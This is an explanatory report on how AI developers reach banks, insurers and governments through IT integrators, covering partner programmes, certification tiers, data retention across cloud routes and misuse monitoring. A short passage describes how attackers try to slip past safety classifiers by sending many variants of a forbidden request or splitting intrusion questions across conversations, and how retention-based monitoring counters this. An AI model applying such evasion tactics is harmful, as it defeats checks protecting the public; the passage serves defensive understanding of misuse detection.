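# How AI developers reach banks, airlines and governments through IT service companies, and who answers for safety

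## The companies between an AI developer and a bank, airline or government

Banks, insurers, airlines and public bodies rarely run all of their own computing. Many pay large IT service companies, such as DXC Technology, Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), Cognizant, HCLTech, IBM and Accenture, to build their systems and often to operate them. In 2026 the companies that train the most capable AI models signed several agreements to sell through these firms. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced alliances with DXC and TCS in June, an expanded one with Cognizant in July and one with HCLTech in October. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models, announced a partnership with IBM in August.

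Agreements of this kind put at least one more company between a model's developer and the people the model affects. A bank that relies on the model may have no dealings with the developer, and the developer may not know how the bank uses it. One company may be able to see a safety problem, while another can stop it, a third has to report it and a fourth pays for the damage.

### Five layers

The chain starts with the developer, which trains the model and sells access to it. The developer decides which requests the model should refuse, writes the usage policy (rules on what customers may do with the model and which safeguards they must use) and chooses when to release a new version or retire an old one. It does not normally choose which of a bank's databases the model can read or what the bank does with the answers.

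A cloud host, usually Amazon, Google or Microsoft, serves the model from its own data centres. It supplies the computing power, accounts and access controls, and it can suspend a customer's account. Hosts also have their own ties to IT service companies. Amazon reported that one of these companies, DXC, had rolled out Amazon Quick, a workplace AI product, to all its staff. It also said DXC was setting up a practice to resell the product, drawing on more than 10,000 Amazon-certified staff.

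The IT service company, or integrator, writes the software around the model, including the standing instructions, the links to the client's records, the checks on the model's output and the screen employees see. It often then runs the system day to day for the client under a contract called a managed service. The integrator makes most of the choices that turn a general-purpose model into a particular bank's tool.

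The client is the bank, insurer, airline or public body. It supplies the data, decides what the system is for, and can require human review, in which a qualified person checks the model's output and can change or reject it before it takes effect. The client also holds the licence or legal mandate, so a regulator will usually question it first.

The last party is the affected person, such as a loan applicant, policyholder, passenger or benefit claimant. They supply personal data but control very little. They can complain, appeal or, when the client is a business, switch to a competitor. They may never learn that anyone besides the client had a part in the decision.

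Some clients use fewer intermediaries. A bank with strong engineers can buy access directly from the developer and build the system itself, or rent the model from a cloud host without hiring an integrator. A developer can send its own engineers to a client. One company can also fill two roles, as Google does when it hosts models it trained.

### Why regulated organisations buy through integrators

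The most obvious reason to use an IT service company is the age of the client's systems. Large organisations build up their IT over many years, and IT Brief New Zealand lists the usual results as separate data stores, tools that do not connect and fragmented workflows. Before a model can be useful there, somebody has to know where the records are stored and what breaks if a field changes. In July, DXC (2026) announced that it had moved more than 400,000 insurance policies onto a single cloud platform for Wilton Re, a client of 20 years, and described the job as one of the largest and most complex it had carried out.

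When IBM (2026) announced its deal with OpenAI, Andy Baldwin of IBM Consulting said the challenge "is not access to AI technologies" but fitting AI securely into complicated organisations. Anthropic made a similar argument about Cognizant, writing that integration takes knowledge of a client's industry, existing systems and rules. Both companies gain if clients believe this, since IBM sells integration and Anthropic sells through integrators. The argument is still hard to dispute, because a developer's engineers are unlikely to know a given insurer's claims system, while an integrator may have run it for decades.

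An integrator that already operates a client's systems has its staff, access rights and service terms in place, so the client can add a model by changing an existing service instead of buying from a new supplier. Lagonsin (2026), in *DXC deepens Anthropic tie-up for mission-critical AI*, interpreted the DXC alliance as making AI part of long-running service contracts, with DXC's scale giving Anthropic a route into large installed systems.

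An integrator can also take on much of the compliance work for the AI component, having done it with the client before. A regulated client generally has to vet a new technology supplier, agree security and audit terms with it, and keep records that a supervisor may ask to see. Public bodies face a further constraint because many of them buy from lists of pre-qualified suppliers, such as the British government's G-Cloud framework, and established integrators tend to be on those lists.

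These are good reasons to buy through an integrator, but they are little evidence that the resulting system is safe. One of them is, if anything, a reason for concern, since a client that depends on its integrator because nobody else understands the old systems is badly placed to check the integrator's work.

### Anthropic's alliance with DXC

On June 11, 2026, Anthropic announced a multi-year global alliance with DXC, which has about 115,000 employees in 70 countries. The two companies plan to bring Claude into the systems that DXC runs to process transactions and claims for banks, airlines, insurers, manufacturers and government agencies. DXC plans to train tens of thousands of forward-deployed engineers, who work inside a client's organisation to build and adapt systems there. DXC (2026) said it would recruit them from its existing staff and have them complete a 90-day certification with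 Anthropic's training academy.

OASIS, DXC's platform for delivering managed services, was the part of the alliance already in use in June. DXC (2026) had launched it on April 28 to combine its own staff with AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by using tools and other software. OASIS runs on top of the client's existing tools, which the client can keep. The agents take in signals from those tools, look for patterns and act on them, whereas a conventional support desk would wait for somebody to report a fault. Claude is the default model behind the agents and also generated most of the platform's code. By the time of the alliance, more than 50 customers were on the platform, and DXC planned to extend it to the rest. A week before the alliance, DXC (2026) had named a regulated customer, the Nordic insurer If, and said it would use OASIS to simplify the insurer's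 technology.

The companies chose four areas to begin with, and the wording of their announcements shows how far along each was:

- In insurance, DXC "will" use Claude to supply agents and to modernise core systems.
- In modernisation, it was already using Claude to analyse and rewrite clients' old code.
- In cybersecurity, it was developing an agent to work around the clock in its security operations centres, the rooms from which its staff watch for attacks.
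- In application services, it was developing agents to maintain the business software that it runs for clients.

Reporting on DXC's results in late July, Channel Dive counted 86 certified engineers and said almost no revenue was expected from the Anthropic work in fiscal 2027. OASIS had done better, growing from 10 customers at launch to 57 customer environments in three months. At the end of October, *DXC CEO Fernandez* (Kovar, 2026) reported that more than 5,700 employees had earned AI certifications since June. That number isn't directly comparable with the 86, because DXC also trains its employees on products from Amazon, Microsoft and others. DXC's chief executive, Raul Fernandez, told analysts that use of OASIS had risen sixfold in a quarter and that two pilots with new customers were under way.

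Fernandez also said that patch management, the routine work of installing software updates, was becoming one of the platform's leading uses. This work is different from settling claims or approving loans, but it still lets agents change systems that a bank or an airline depends on, and a bad update can stop payments. On November 24, DXC (2026) followed with a more specialised product, Frontier Code Assurance, a managed service that uses the model Claude Mythos to look for security flaws in a client's code and help fix them.

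Insurance, one of the four starting areas, may leave DXC. In October, *DXC in Advanced Talks to Sell Insurance Software Unit for $2.4 Billion* (Vinn, 2026) reported that the investment firm Eldridge Industries was close to buying DXC's insurance software and services division to combine it with Zinnia, its own insurance technology business. Later that month Fernandez confirmed that discussions were under way but gave no details. A sale would give insurers around the world a new integrator, but the June announcements committed only DXC and Anthropic. Anyone relying on an integrator's promises about AI therefore runs the risk that the business will be sold to a company that didn't make them.

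### The TCS, Cognizant, HCLTech and IBM deals

The other four deals resemble DXC's, though in most of them even less was running at the start. TCS is the clearest case. Anthropic described the work with TCS as already underway, but the four examples that follow are all things that TCS or its businesses "will" do. The largest concerns Diligenta, TCS's British life and pensions business, which has more than 22 million policyholders and plans to use Claude to improve their customer experience. The Financial Conduct Authority regulates Diligenta (Tarre, 2026, *TCS teams up with Anthropic on Claude for enterprises*). TCS will therefore be the integrator for a regulated business in its own group, which brings the two layers closer together and perhaps reduces scrutiny.

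Cognizant (2026) described three finished pieces of client work, in manufacturing, life sciences and insurance. A contract-reading system for a biopharmaceutical company cut review time by up to 40 percent and raised extraction accuracy above 88 percent. A tool for insurance underwriters saved each of them about eight hours a week. These are the companies' own figures, published without an explanation of how they were measured, and the accounts differ slightly. Cognizant says research now takes "about a minute", while Anthropic says it takes "minutes". The accuracy figure is more useful to a regulated client than the time savings. At 88 percent, roughly one extracted item in eight is wrong, so somebody still has to read the contract.

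HCLTech (2026) announced its partnership with Anthropic on October 12. According to The New Indian Express' *HCLTech partners with Anthropic to expand enterprise AI deployment with safety controls* (2026), the company will build Claude into AI Force, its engineering platform, with human oversight for "high-impact changes". How much people check will depend on which changes count as high-impact. Gandharv (2026), in *HCLTech Sets Up Anthropic Business Unit*, adds that forward-deployed engineers will help provide secure test environments for clients.

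IBM's partnership with OpenAI is also mostly a plan, apart from some cybersecurity work that began in June. The table compares the four deals.

| Deal and date (2026) | Sectors | Live at the announcement | Planned | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCS and Anthropic, June 11 | Financial services, public services, healthcare, life sciences, aviation, telecoms, medical technology | No specific client system | Claude for 50,000 TCS staff; use at Diligenta; products for insurance claims and bank lending | Anthropic; Tarre |
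| Cognizant and Anthropic, July 27 | Manufacturing, life sciences, insurance; further work underway in financial services and telecoms | Customer portal for a manufacturer; contract system for a biopharmaceutical company; research tool for underwriters | Claude in software development at Travelport, a travel technology company | Cognizant |
| HCLTech and Anthropic, October 12 | Banks, hospitals, telecoms, manufacturers | No specific client system | A dedicated business unit; Claude in AI Force and in HCLTech's own software products | The New Indian Express |
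| IBM and OpenAI, August 13 | Financial services, government, telecoms, retail | IBM's part in OpenAI's Daybreak cyber-defence programme | OpenAI models in IBM's consulting platform; thousands of certified staff; forward-deployed units | IBM |

Under these deals, an integrator can still work with other developers. Cognizant calls its strategy "model-agnostic", and Fernandez described DXC's approach as multi-platform. An integrator may therefore have a lot of influence over which model a client's system uses, and may be able to replace it later. A client that wants a say in that choice would be wise to address it in the contract.

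### An invented example: the lending assistant

A hypothetical mid-sized bank in the European Union offers personal loans. An integrator already runs much of the bank's IT as a managed service, and the bank asks it to add a lending assistant.

The assistant is an agent. When a loan application arrives, it reads the form and payslips, looks up the applicant's accounts in the bank's core system, estimates whether she can afford the repayments, and drafts a recommendation with reasons. A loan officer reads the draft and can change or reject it before the bank replies. A developer made the model, and a cloud host serves it from a data centre in the EU. The integrator holds the account with the host and maintains the assistant day to day. The bank has a contract with the integrator but not with the developer.

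The bank is fictional, but the product is close to one that a real integrator, TCS, intends to sell. TCS plans to build offerings on Claude, including lending advisory for banks, and to have its own teams implement and run them for clients.

Suppose that after some months the assistant begins to underestimate the income of self-employed applicants, whose earnings vary from month to month. The applicant gets a refusal, and the loan officer sees a draft with a figure and a reason, much like all the others. Neither can tell from this whether the fault lies in the developer's model, the integrator's software or the bank's records.

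## How developers recruit, rank and reward integrators

A bank hiring an integrator will want some sign that the company knows how to work with the developer's model. Developers provide one through partner programmes, which train integrators' staff, rank the companies and help pay for their projects. Anthropic launched the Claude Partner Network in March 2026, and OpenAI opened the OpenAI Partner Network in July. A high rank is evidence that an integrator has trained many people and put many systems into use, but it is much weaker evidence that those systems work well.

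### Joining the Claude Partner Network

An integrator applies through an online portal, the Claude Partner Hub. Anthropic's *Claude Partner Network Agreement* requires Anthropic's written approval of the application and gives Anthropic sole discretion over the applicant's tier. Joining is free, and new members start at the entry level, Registered, where they commit to having at least 10 certified staff, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Services Track and Partner Hub of the Claude Partner Network* (2026). Millward (2026), in *Anthropic Hits 85,000 Claude Certifications, Eyes Partner Training Expansion*, reports that about 42,000 companies had registered by late August, but fewer than 2,000 of them had any certified staff.

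The integrator's employees then take exams. Each certificate belongs to the employee, so the company loses credit for it when that person leaves. Anthropic's *Four role-based certifications for the people who put Claude to work* describes one credential for everyday users (including non-technical staff), one for developers who build applications, and two for architects who design agent systems. Pearson, an education company, supervises the exams and checks each candidate's identity.

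A certified employee counts towards the company's tier only if the certificate is current and the employee has used Claude in the past 90 days. The published rule makes no distinction between credentials, so a project manager with the everyday-use certificate seems to count as much as a senior architect. Anthropic combines the headcount with two other measures:

| Tier | Active certified people | Customers with live systems | Public customer stories | Other conditions |
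|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select | 10 | 2 in the past 12 months | 1 | None published |
| Preferred | 100 | 15 | 3 | None published |
| Global Premier | 1,000 | 100, across at least three regions | 15 | Joint business plan with named executive sponsors |

Anthropic applies the same thresholds to all firms and says that size "doesn't lower the bar or raise the tier", but small firms have more difficulty reaching the higher tiers. A ten-person consultancy can reach Select if every employee passes an exam, but it would have to hire 90 more people to reach Preferred.

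Anthropic updates each company's figures daily and verifies its standing every quarter. It promotes companies on January 1 and July 1, with an extra round on October 1 in 2026. With narrow exceptions, it demotes them only at a December 31 review, after 90 days' notice and a chance to make up the shortfall. A company that loses half its certified staff in February can therefore keep its rank for most of the year.

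Clients can look up a company's tier, certified team, deployments and references in a public directory, and integrators advertise their place in it. In October, Sugue (2026) reported in *Making Sense joins Anthropic's Claude partner network* on a consulting firm that had just reached the Select tier. That month, HCLTech put "Global Premier Partnership" in the headline announcing its own deal.

Some of the largest numbers in circulation are pledges of future certifications. In July, Anthropic published pledges from ten large partners that total 200,000, including 50,000 from Accenture, 30,000 from PwC and 20,000 from DXC. At the end of August, the whole network had about 75,000 certified people. Channel Dive counted 86 certified engineers at DXC in late July, far below the company's pledge, although that figure may leave out employees with other Claude certificates.

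### Joining the OpenAI Partner Network

OpenAI (2026) announced its programme on June 14, with three tiers called Select, Advanced and Elite. Partners move up based on sales performance, technical capability, deployment experience and co-selling (pursuing clients jointly with OpenAI's sales staff). The announcement gives no thresholds, so a client can't tell from it how an Elite partner differs from an Advanced one.

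Colleen Kapase, who runs OpenAI's partner programme, described how it assesses partners in CRN's *OpenAI Unveils Partner Program, $150M Investment; Channel Chief Sees ‘Massive Opportunity’ Ahead*. A partner must first earn a specialisation in an area such as cybersecurity or agents. OpenAI then looks at how many sales opportunities it is working on with the partner and how many projects the partner has delivered. Elite partners must also send people to OpenAI's headquarters, where its forward-deployed engineers train them and test them on real-world case studies.

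OpenAI's main target was 300,000 certified consultants by the end of 2026, and Kapase spoke in June of certifying 300,000 "individuals". By November, OpenAI was counting badges. *OpenAI Partner Network Hits 2,500 Partners And 300K Badges* (Haranas, 2026) reported that the programme had about 2,500 partners and that Kapase expected to pass 300,000 badges that month. Five days later, *OpenAI Channel Chief* (Haranas, 2026) described the 300,000 badges as already earned.

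OpenAI has therefore issued 300,000 badges, but it may not have reached the goal it announced, because one consultant can presumably earn several. Anthropic publishes counts of both people and certificates, and in August its 75,000 certified people held 85,000 certificates. At the same ratio, 300,000 badges would belong to roughly 265,000 people. OpenAI offers around 15 different badges, so the true number could be much lower.

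Google, the third large developer, already had a long-running partner programme, the Google Cloud Partner Network. OpenAI recruited Kapase, who had led partner programmes at Google Cloud. CRN's *OpenAI’s Inaugural Partner Network Is Officially Live; What Partners Need To Know* reports that Philip Larson, now a senior director of OpenAI's network, previously managed Google's. These hires may be one reason OpenAI's programme closely resembles those of older software companies, with tiers, specialisations and joint selling.

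### Where the money goes

Anthropic has committed $100 million to its network, and OpenAI has committed $150 million to its own. Anthropic said its fund would cover training, technical support and shared marketing. In August, Steve Corfield, its head of partnerships, said it would also cover proofs of concept, simple first versions of products and a fund for investing in customers' projects (Millward, 2026, *Anthropic’s Corfield On AI Skills, Partner Growth, Enterprise Adoption*). OpenAI's money goes to similar things, including marketing and part of the cost of delivering projects. Kapase said one purpose was to help "offset the cost to get to usage or agent development".

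This can make a client's first project cheaper, but it also means the developer may be subsidising the trial the client uses to decide whether to buy. Most of the spending the two companies describe helps to launch a system. Neither mentions paying for checks on it a year later, although technical support could include some.

Integrators can also earn money for introducing customers. Under its *Referral Partner Program Terms and Conditions*, Anthropic pays partners a fee when a company they introduced signs a contract within six months. The fee depends on what the new customer pays under its first order and excludes renewals and expansions. The partner's fee therefore stays the same whether the customer later expands its use or leaves.

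Anthropic keeps this referral fee separate from its tiers, so an integrator can reach the top tier without referring anybody. In OpenAI's programme, by contrast, joint selling counts towards rank. The fee can still affect the advice a client receives. A bank may ask its integrator which model to use without knowing that the integrator can earn a commission by recommending Anthropic's, and the referral terms don't require the integrator to mention it. Partners that use programme benefits on public-sector projects, however, have to tell the public body in writing. A private client would be wise to ask for the same disclosure.

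### What the exams cover

Corfield said Anthropic wants its certificates to become "the proof that somebody can deploy AI safely". The outline of its architect exam at foundation level doesn't go that far. CloudThat's *Claude Certified Architect Foundations Exam Guide*, from a training company, describes 60 scenario-based questions in two hours, a pass mark of 720 out of 1,000 and a price of $125. The questions fall into five areas:

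- The design of agent systems makes up 27 percent.
- The configuration of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, makes up 20 percent.
- Prompt engineering, the writing of effective instructions for a model, makes up another 20 percent.
- Tool design accounts for 18 percent, including the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to other software.
- Context management, which concerns the information a model has in front of it as it works, accounts for 15 percent.

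None of the five areas is named for safety, security or the rules of a particular industry, though safety questions can still come up within them. Anyone who designs a tool for an agent has to decide what the agent may do with it, and freeCodeCamp's *Claude Certified Architect Foundations* teaches candidates to build agent workflows that include verifying results. But the scenarios listed in an unofficial study guide, *Claude Certified Architect — Foundations Certification*, are general: customer support, research, software development and extracting data from documents. A candidate could do well on all of these without knowing what a bank must tell a rejected loan applicant.

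Anthropic's professional-level architect exam comes closer, since it covers governance and evaluation as well as the design of large systems. The published criteria don't require a company to have anyone with that certificate to reach any of the three tiers.

OpenAI has said less about what its tests contain. Its badges cover subjects such as building agents, cybersecurity and ChatGPT. In November, it introduced 18 competencies for partner companies, including 14 for particular industries, which seem closer to what a regulated client needs. When Kapase explained the competencies, she said that OpenAI looks at where it is "co-selling" and "deploying" with a partner. An industry competency may therefore show that a partner has done business in that industry, rather than that it has passed an exam on the industry's rules.

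Certificates also go out of date. Kapase told CRN that OpenAI was putting out major releases every six weeks, so partners could no longer certify in January and sell for the rest of the year. Anthropic's 90-day rule partly addresses this by excluding people who have stopped using Claude, but it doesn't show that the remaining people have learned how a new version behaves.

### What the tiers leave out

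The published criteria count people, deployments and references, plus sales in OpenAI's case, but not incidents, failed audits or abandoned projects. If the fictional bank's integrator is an Anthropic partner, the bank becomes one of the integrator's live customers on the day the lending assistant starts work. When the assistant's income estimates go wrong some months later, the integrator's figures don't change, and if the bank had already agreed to a public success story, that would still count.

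Customer stories are a weak check because an integrator needs only its most satisfied clients to take part. The required share also falls as a company rises, from half of customers at Select (one story for two customers) to 15 percent at Global Premier (15 stories for 100 customers). A Global Premier company could therefore keep its rank even if the other 85 customers were all disappointed.

Anthropic's partner agreement requires partners to report investigations and complaints connected with the programme. It also allows Anthropic to inspect their records and to remove a partner whose breach of the usage policy creates a safety risk. These powers could get a dangerous integrator out of the network, but they do little to help a bank compare two integrators in good standing, because the directory entry that Anthropic describes has no place for investigations, complaints or breaches. Anthropic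 has more detailed rules in its Partner Program Guide, which partners read in the portal, and these may include further checks.

Both developers have talked about measuring quality. Corfield told Millward that Anthropic was considering how to introduce a customer success score and get "a view on deployment quality". In June, Karl Kadon, Anthropic's head of partner experience, described a payment, planned for later in the year, for deployments that clearly improve customers' results (CRN's *Anthropic Targets Enterprise AI Growth With Services Partner Track, Outcome-Based Incentives*). Kapase said OpenAI would "probably" use customer satisfaction data over time.

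These measures would be an improvement, but the customer in each case is the bank, not the loan applicant. A lending assistant that wrongly rejects applicants may still save the bank's staff hours of work, and the bank may be very satisfied with it until somebody checks the refusals. If rankings counted incidents, an integrator could protect its rank by reporting fewer of them. Outside audits of a sample of live systems would be harder to manipulate but more expensive.

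### Does certification improve the work?

A bank with few AI experts of its own is probably better off with an integrator that has been through a developer's testing and training than with one that hasn't. A supervised exam is better evidence of skill than attendance at a course, and Anthropic's tiers require partners to have systems in production, which are much harder to deliver than demonstrations. Anthropic has also placed its own applied AI specialists in the teams of several Global Premier partners, and partners can take the same introductory applied AI training as its employees.

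The programmes are also sales operations, as the people who run them openly acknowledge. Kapase told Haranas which OpenAI products could make partners the most money. Kadon said that Anthropic's tiers can differ by a partner's reach and its ability to invest alongside Anthropic, and not necessarily by proficiency. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Updates Partner Program As Enterprise AI Adoption Grows* reported that partners gain "a great deal of credibility" when they look for business.

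Because headcount determines rank, integrators have a reason to certify people in bulk. The number of certified Claude consultants rose from about 10,000 in early June to 75,000 at the end of August. *Claude Certified Architect Foundations*, a $9.99 crash course on Apple Books, promises a pass in a weekend, whereas CloudThat reports that Anthropic recommends about six months of practical experience first. The advertisement suggests that many candidates are under pressure to pass quickly, but it is poor evidence of how easy the exam is, and some of the people who pass after a weekend will have years of experience.

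There appears to be no independent study of whether certified teams build safer or more accurate systems than uncertified ones. Until there is, it seems reasonable to treat a certificate as evidence that one person has basic technical knowledge, and a tier mostly as a measure of how much business a company does with the model. A bank could learn more by asking which certified people will work on its system, which exams they passed, and whether it can speak to a client that doesn't appear in the integrator's success stories.

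In September, Anthropic chose Accenture, one of its Global Premier partners, to work inside Anthropic as an independent evaluator of its AI. According to Anthropic's *Partnerships*, both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Accenture may have the staff and experience to do it well, but a damaging finding about Claude could hurt its own consulting business. Clients therefore have reason to be cautious about giving its evaluations the same weight as those of an organisation with no commercial interest in the results.

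### Developers' own service companies

Developers are also building ways to reach clients without a traditional integrator. Anthropic and several financial firms launched Ode, an AI services company that has since bought another, Casper Studios. OpenAI launched a services business soon after Anthropic announced its plans, according to a story linked in Haranas's *OpenAI Seeks ‘Both Large And Small’ Partners* (2026). OpenAI also has its own forward-deployed engineers.

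Both developers therefore rank integrators while competing with them for some of the same work. Corfield denied that this takes business from partners, telling Millward that Anthropic has a small staff and wants to grow through other companies. Tony Olzak, chief technology officer of the integrator Trace3, agreed, and expects developers' engineers to create demand by building early versions that clients then need help to expand. Both men have reasons to present the relationship as friendly, but the partners' scale supports their view for now. Partners have pledged to certify 200,000 people, and Ode would have to become enormous to replace them.

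A bank that hired Ode would have a shorter chain of suppliers, and when something went wrong, it could probably get help faster from people who understand the model. But the advice it got would be less independent. An integrator that works with several developers can recommend a rival's model or tell the client that the current one isn't good enough. Ode, which Anthropic helped to create, has less reason to do either.

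## How the model is connected to a client's systems, and who can see what it does

Whichever integrator a bank hires, how the model connects to the bank's records determines which companies can read a loan applicant's details and whether anyone can later work out why the bank refused the loan.

### One loan application, step by step

Suppose a self-employed photographer applies for a loan at the fictional bank by filling in a form on its website and uploading her invoices. The bank decides which employees can open her file, can lock any of them out, and normally keeps a log of who looked at it.

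The integrator's application then fetches her account history from the bank's core system, using a login that belongs to the software rather than to a person. The bank formally sets the limits of this login, but an integrator that runs the bank's IT probably administers it too. If the login can read every customer's account, the assistant can too. The core system can refuse lookups outside the limits and should record every lookup.

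Next, the application assembles a prompt from the integrator's standing instructions, the photographer's details and a list of tools available to the model. It sends the prompt to the cloud host, which checks whether the account may use that model. On Google Cloud, this check uses the access and network rules the customer already applies to its other systems, according to ERP Today's *Managed Claude on Google Cloud Shows the Model-Governance War Is Heating Up*. Depending on the route, the host or the developer may also run classifiers (automated filters for signs of misuse) and block the request.

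The model can't open the bank's database itself. To get the photographer's balance, it returns a short piece of text naming a tool and a customer number, and the integrator's application controls whether the lookup runs. The application is the best place for strict limits because it can reject a lookup for any other customer, whatever caused the model to return that customer's number. However, an integrator can leave out Anthropic's web search and code execution tools but can't approve each call before it runs, because Anthropic runs those tools on its own servers.

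Finally, the loan officer reviews the draft, and the core system records the decision under the officer's name. It may not record the draft, the prompt or the model version. Unless the integrator's application saved those records, nobody will be able to tell months later whether the model misread the invoices or never received them.

The bank can't assume that the host has a copy of the requests and responses. Google Cloud customers have to switch on logging themselves. They can record only a fraction of the traffic to save money, and the log omits exchanges larger than 10 megabytes. For customers who use Claude through Microsoft, Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* recommends a rolling log of at least 30 days, but a rejected applicant could easily take longer than that to complain.

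### Who stores the prompts on each route

A bank or its integrator can buy access to Claude directly from Anthropic, which then handles the data itself. For its most capable models, the Fable and Mythos series, Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs for at least 30 days, according to its *Covered Models*. Anthropic employees can't read them by default, but a small group of approved reviewers may do so in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags something. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes a tamper-proof log of every such access. Anthropic keeps material flagged as a breach of its usage policy for up to two years and classifier scores for up to seven years. OpenAI has a similar default for its own interface, keeping abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days.

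Amazon Bedrock, the service through which Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out models, gives the developer the least access to the client's data. For up to 30 days, AWS stores everything customers send to the Fable models, and its staff may review it, but AWS's *Data retention* states that AWS doesn't share the content with the developer. For most OpenAI models, AWS stores only the traffic that classifiers flag, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

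These rules are recent. In June, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers had to agree to send prompts and outputs to Anthropic to use the model. AWS has since dropped that condition, so a bank that last checked the terms in June would be wrong about who reads its data.

It is less clear who can see a client's data on Google Cloud. Google Cloud leaves prompt logging off by default for ordinary models from other developers. It logs all prompts and responses for up to 30 days for models it classes as "Advanced AI", including Fable, Mythos and several GPT models, and both Google and the developer run automated checks on them. Google Cloud also tells customers that they must share this data with Anthropic to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, but Anthropic says that the retained data stays in Google's cloud. One account may be out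 of date, or they may describe different arrangements, since Google offers both a version of Claude that it manages and one that Anthropic manages. A bank would be wise to get written confirmation of where its data is kept and who can see it.

Anthropic runs its Claude models in Microsoft Foundry, even when the computers belong to Microsoft. Microsoft supplies the login system, access controls and bill, and its tools can block responses that break a customer's rules. But Anthropic handles the data on the customer's behalf, which makes it the data processor. Some Claude models run on Microsoft's infrastructure, and their flagged content stays there for Anthropic to review. Fable and Mythos run only on Anthropic's infrastructure. For models that Microsoft sells directly, Microsoft does the screening itself and its staff may analyse prompts, though customers it classes as "managed" can apply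 to change this.

Foundry would also be a poor fit for the fictional bank, which wants its data to stay in the EU, because the only regional option for Claude on Foundry keeps processing in the United States. InfoQ (2026) quoted a Reddit user who said a big Dutch bank didn't allow Anthropic's models through Foundry because of how it handles data. An anonymous comment is weak evidence about that bank, but Anthropic's documentation confirms that there is no European option.

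An integrator's platform, such as DXC's OASIS, connects to the model through one of these routes and can add another set of logs. When Anthropic announced its alliance with DXC, it didn't say which route requests from OASIS take, how long DXC keeps them or which DXC employees can read them. The client has to settle these points in its contract with DXC.

The table shows the usual treatment of each developer's strongest models, before any special arrangement.

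| Route | Who stores prompts and outputs | How long | Who monitors for abuse | What the developer receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own interface | Anthropic | At least 30 days | Anthropic | All content, with limits on which staff can read it |
| OpenAI's own interface | OpenAI | Up to 30 days | OpenAI | Logs that may include content |
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | AWS | Up to 30 days | AWS | No content |
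| Claude on Google Cloud | Google | Up to 30 days | Google and Anthropic | Google and Anthropic give different accounts |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | At least 30 days | Anthropic | The same as on its own interface |
| DXC OASIS | As on the route underneath, plus any logs DXC keeps | Depends on the route and DXC's contract | As on the route underneath, plus any checks by DXC | Depends on the route |

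### Is zero data retention still available?

Under zero data retention (ZDR), the developer or host doesn't store a prompt or its answer after returning the answer. Regulated clients value this because each extra company that holds customer data creates work. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that businesses have to tell all their customers about new data vendors and update their contracts.

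Despite its name, zero data retention (ZDR) has exceptions, and Anthropic may still keep flagged conversations for up to two years. ZDR also doesn't cover many features, including file storage, batch processing and the built-in connector for the Model Context Protocol. In *API and data retention*, Anthropic warns customers not to rely on its interface to block those features. A programmer at the integrator could add one to the lending assistant, and it would work normally while Anthropic stored applicants' data under its standard policy. Anthropic's arrangement for American health data is stricter, because the interface rejects most requests that use an ineligible feature.

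On June 9, Anthropic stopped offering ordinary ZDR for its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, unless it expressly agrees to an exception. The restriction doesn't cover other models, such as Claude Opus 5.5. It may therefore never affect the fictional bank, because a less capable model is probably good enough to read invoices and draft a recommendation. A bank that wants Fable for harder work has to accept retention or qualify for a special arrangement.

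Anthropic has given eligible customers temporary zero data retention on the Fable models while it completes a replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). On Bedrock, this temporary arrangement runs until December 31, 2026. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that EFS entered public beta in late November.

OpenAI still offers zero data retention (ZDR) on its strongest models to customers it approves. Those customers become responsible for making sure their users follow OpenAI's policies. OpenAI can also withdraw a model from ZDR for a particular customer, with written notice, and in cases of severe risk it may then keep flagged content and have people read it. Both developers' promises have conditions, but OpenAI's is currently closer to what a bank would understand by "zero".

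### Confidentiality and the search for misuse

Anthropic keeps data because some attacks are invisible in a single request. An attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden question, hoping one gets through. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave another example, in which somebody asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. A system can't connect the two if it deletes each exchange right after checking it.

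Anthropic expected its customers to dislike the rule. In a risk report that Axios quoted, it called retention a danger to its business but "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". Microsoft sells Claude but reportedly restricted its own employees' use of Fable 5 because of the 30-day requirement (TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review*). Banks have a stronger objection because most of the data belongs to their customers, who never agreed to let an AI company keep it.

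Both developers now propose to leave the data with the customer and send software to inspect it. With Anthropic's EFS, the customer can store its logs in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems examine a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, or the use of stolen credentials. Alerts go to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to read the content. Anthropic says it developed the system with more than 100 customers and consulted a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest American banks.

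OpenAI's Private Safety Processing is similar but gives the developer more information. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI sees its category and severity and uses them to decide whether to act against the account. The customer can share the conversation to appeal, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Anthropic's announcement doesn't cover what happens if a customer ignores an alert.

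These designs seem much better than storing everything or storing nothing, but they have a drawback for safety. If the developer's staff can't open a flagged conversation, they will find it harder to learn which alerts were false, and harder still to learn what the software missed. It is also unclear how well either system could link the same attacker's activity at different banks when each bank holds its own logs.

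### When the integrator holds the account

The developers and hosts address their terms to "the customer". In the lending example, the integrator is the customer because it has the account with the host. AWS sends its questions about suspected abuse to the email address on the account and may suspend access if nobody replies. The bank doesn't receive these emails, so it could lose its lending assistant because somebody at the integrator overlooked one.

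Consent to data retention also depends on who owns the account. On Bedrock, an administrator can turn on 30-day retention with a single command. On Google Cloud, a user with the right permission accepts the logging terms once for each project and must confirm that they can bind their organisation. If the project belongs to the integrator, the user is confirming that they can bind the integrator, not the bank. AWS lets an organisation require zero retention across all its accounts, which would prevent an administrator from turning on 30-day retention, but the bank can do this only if it owns the accounts.

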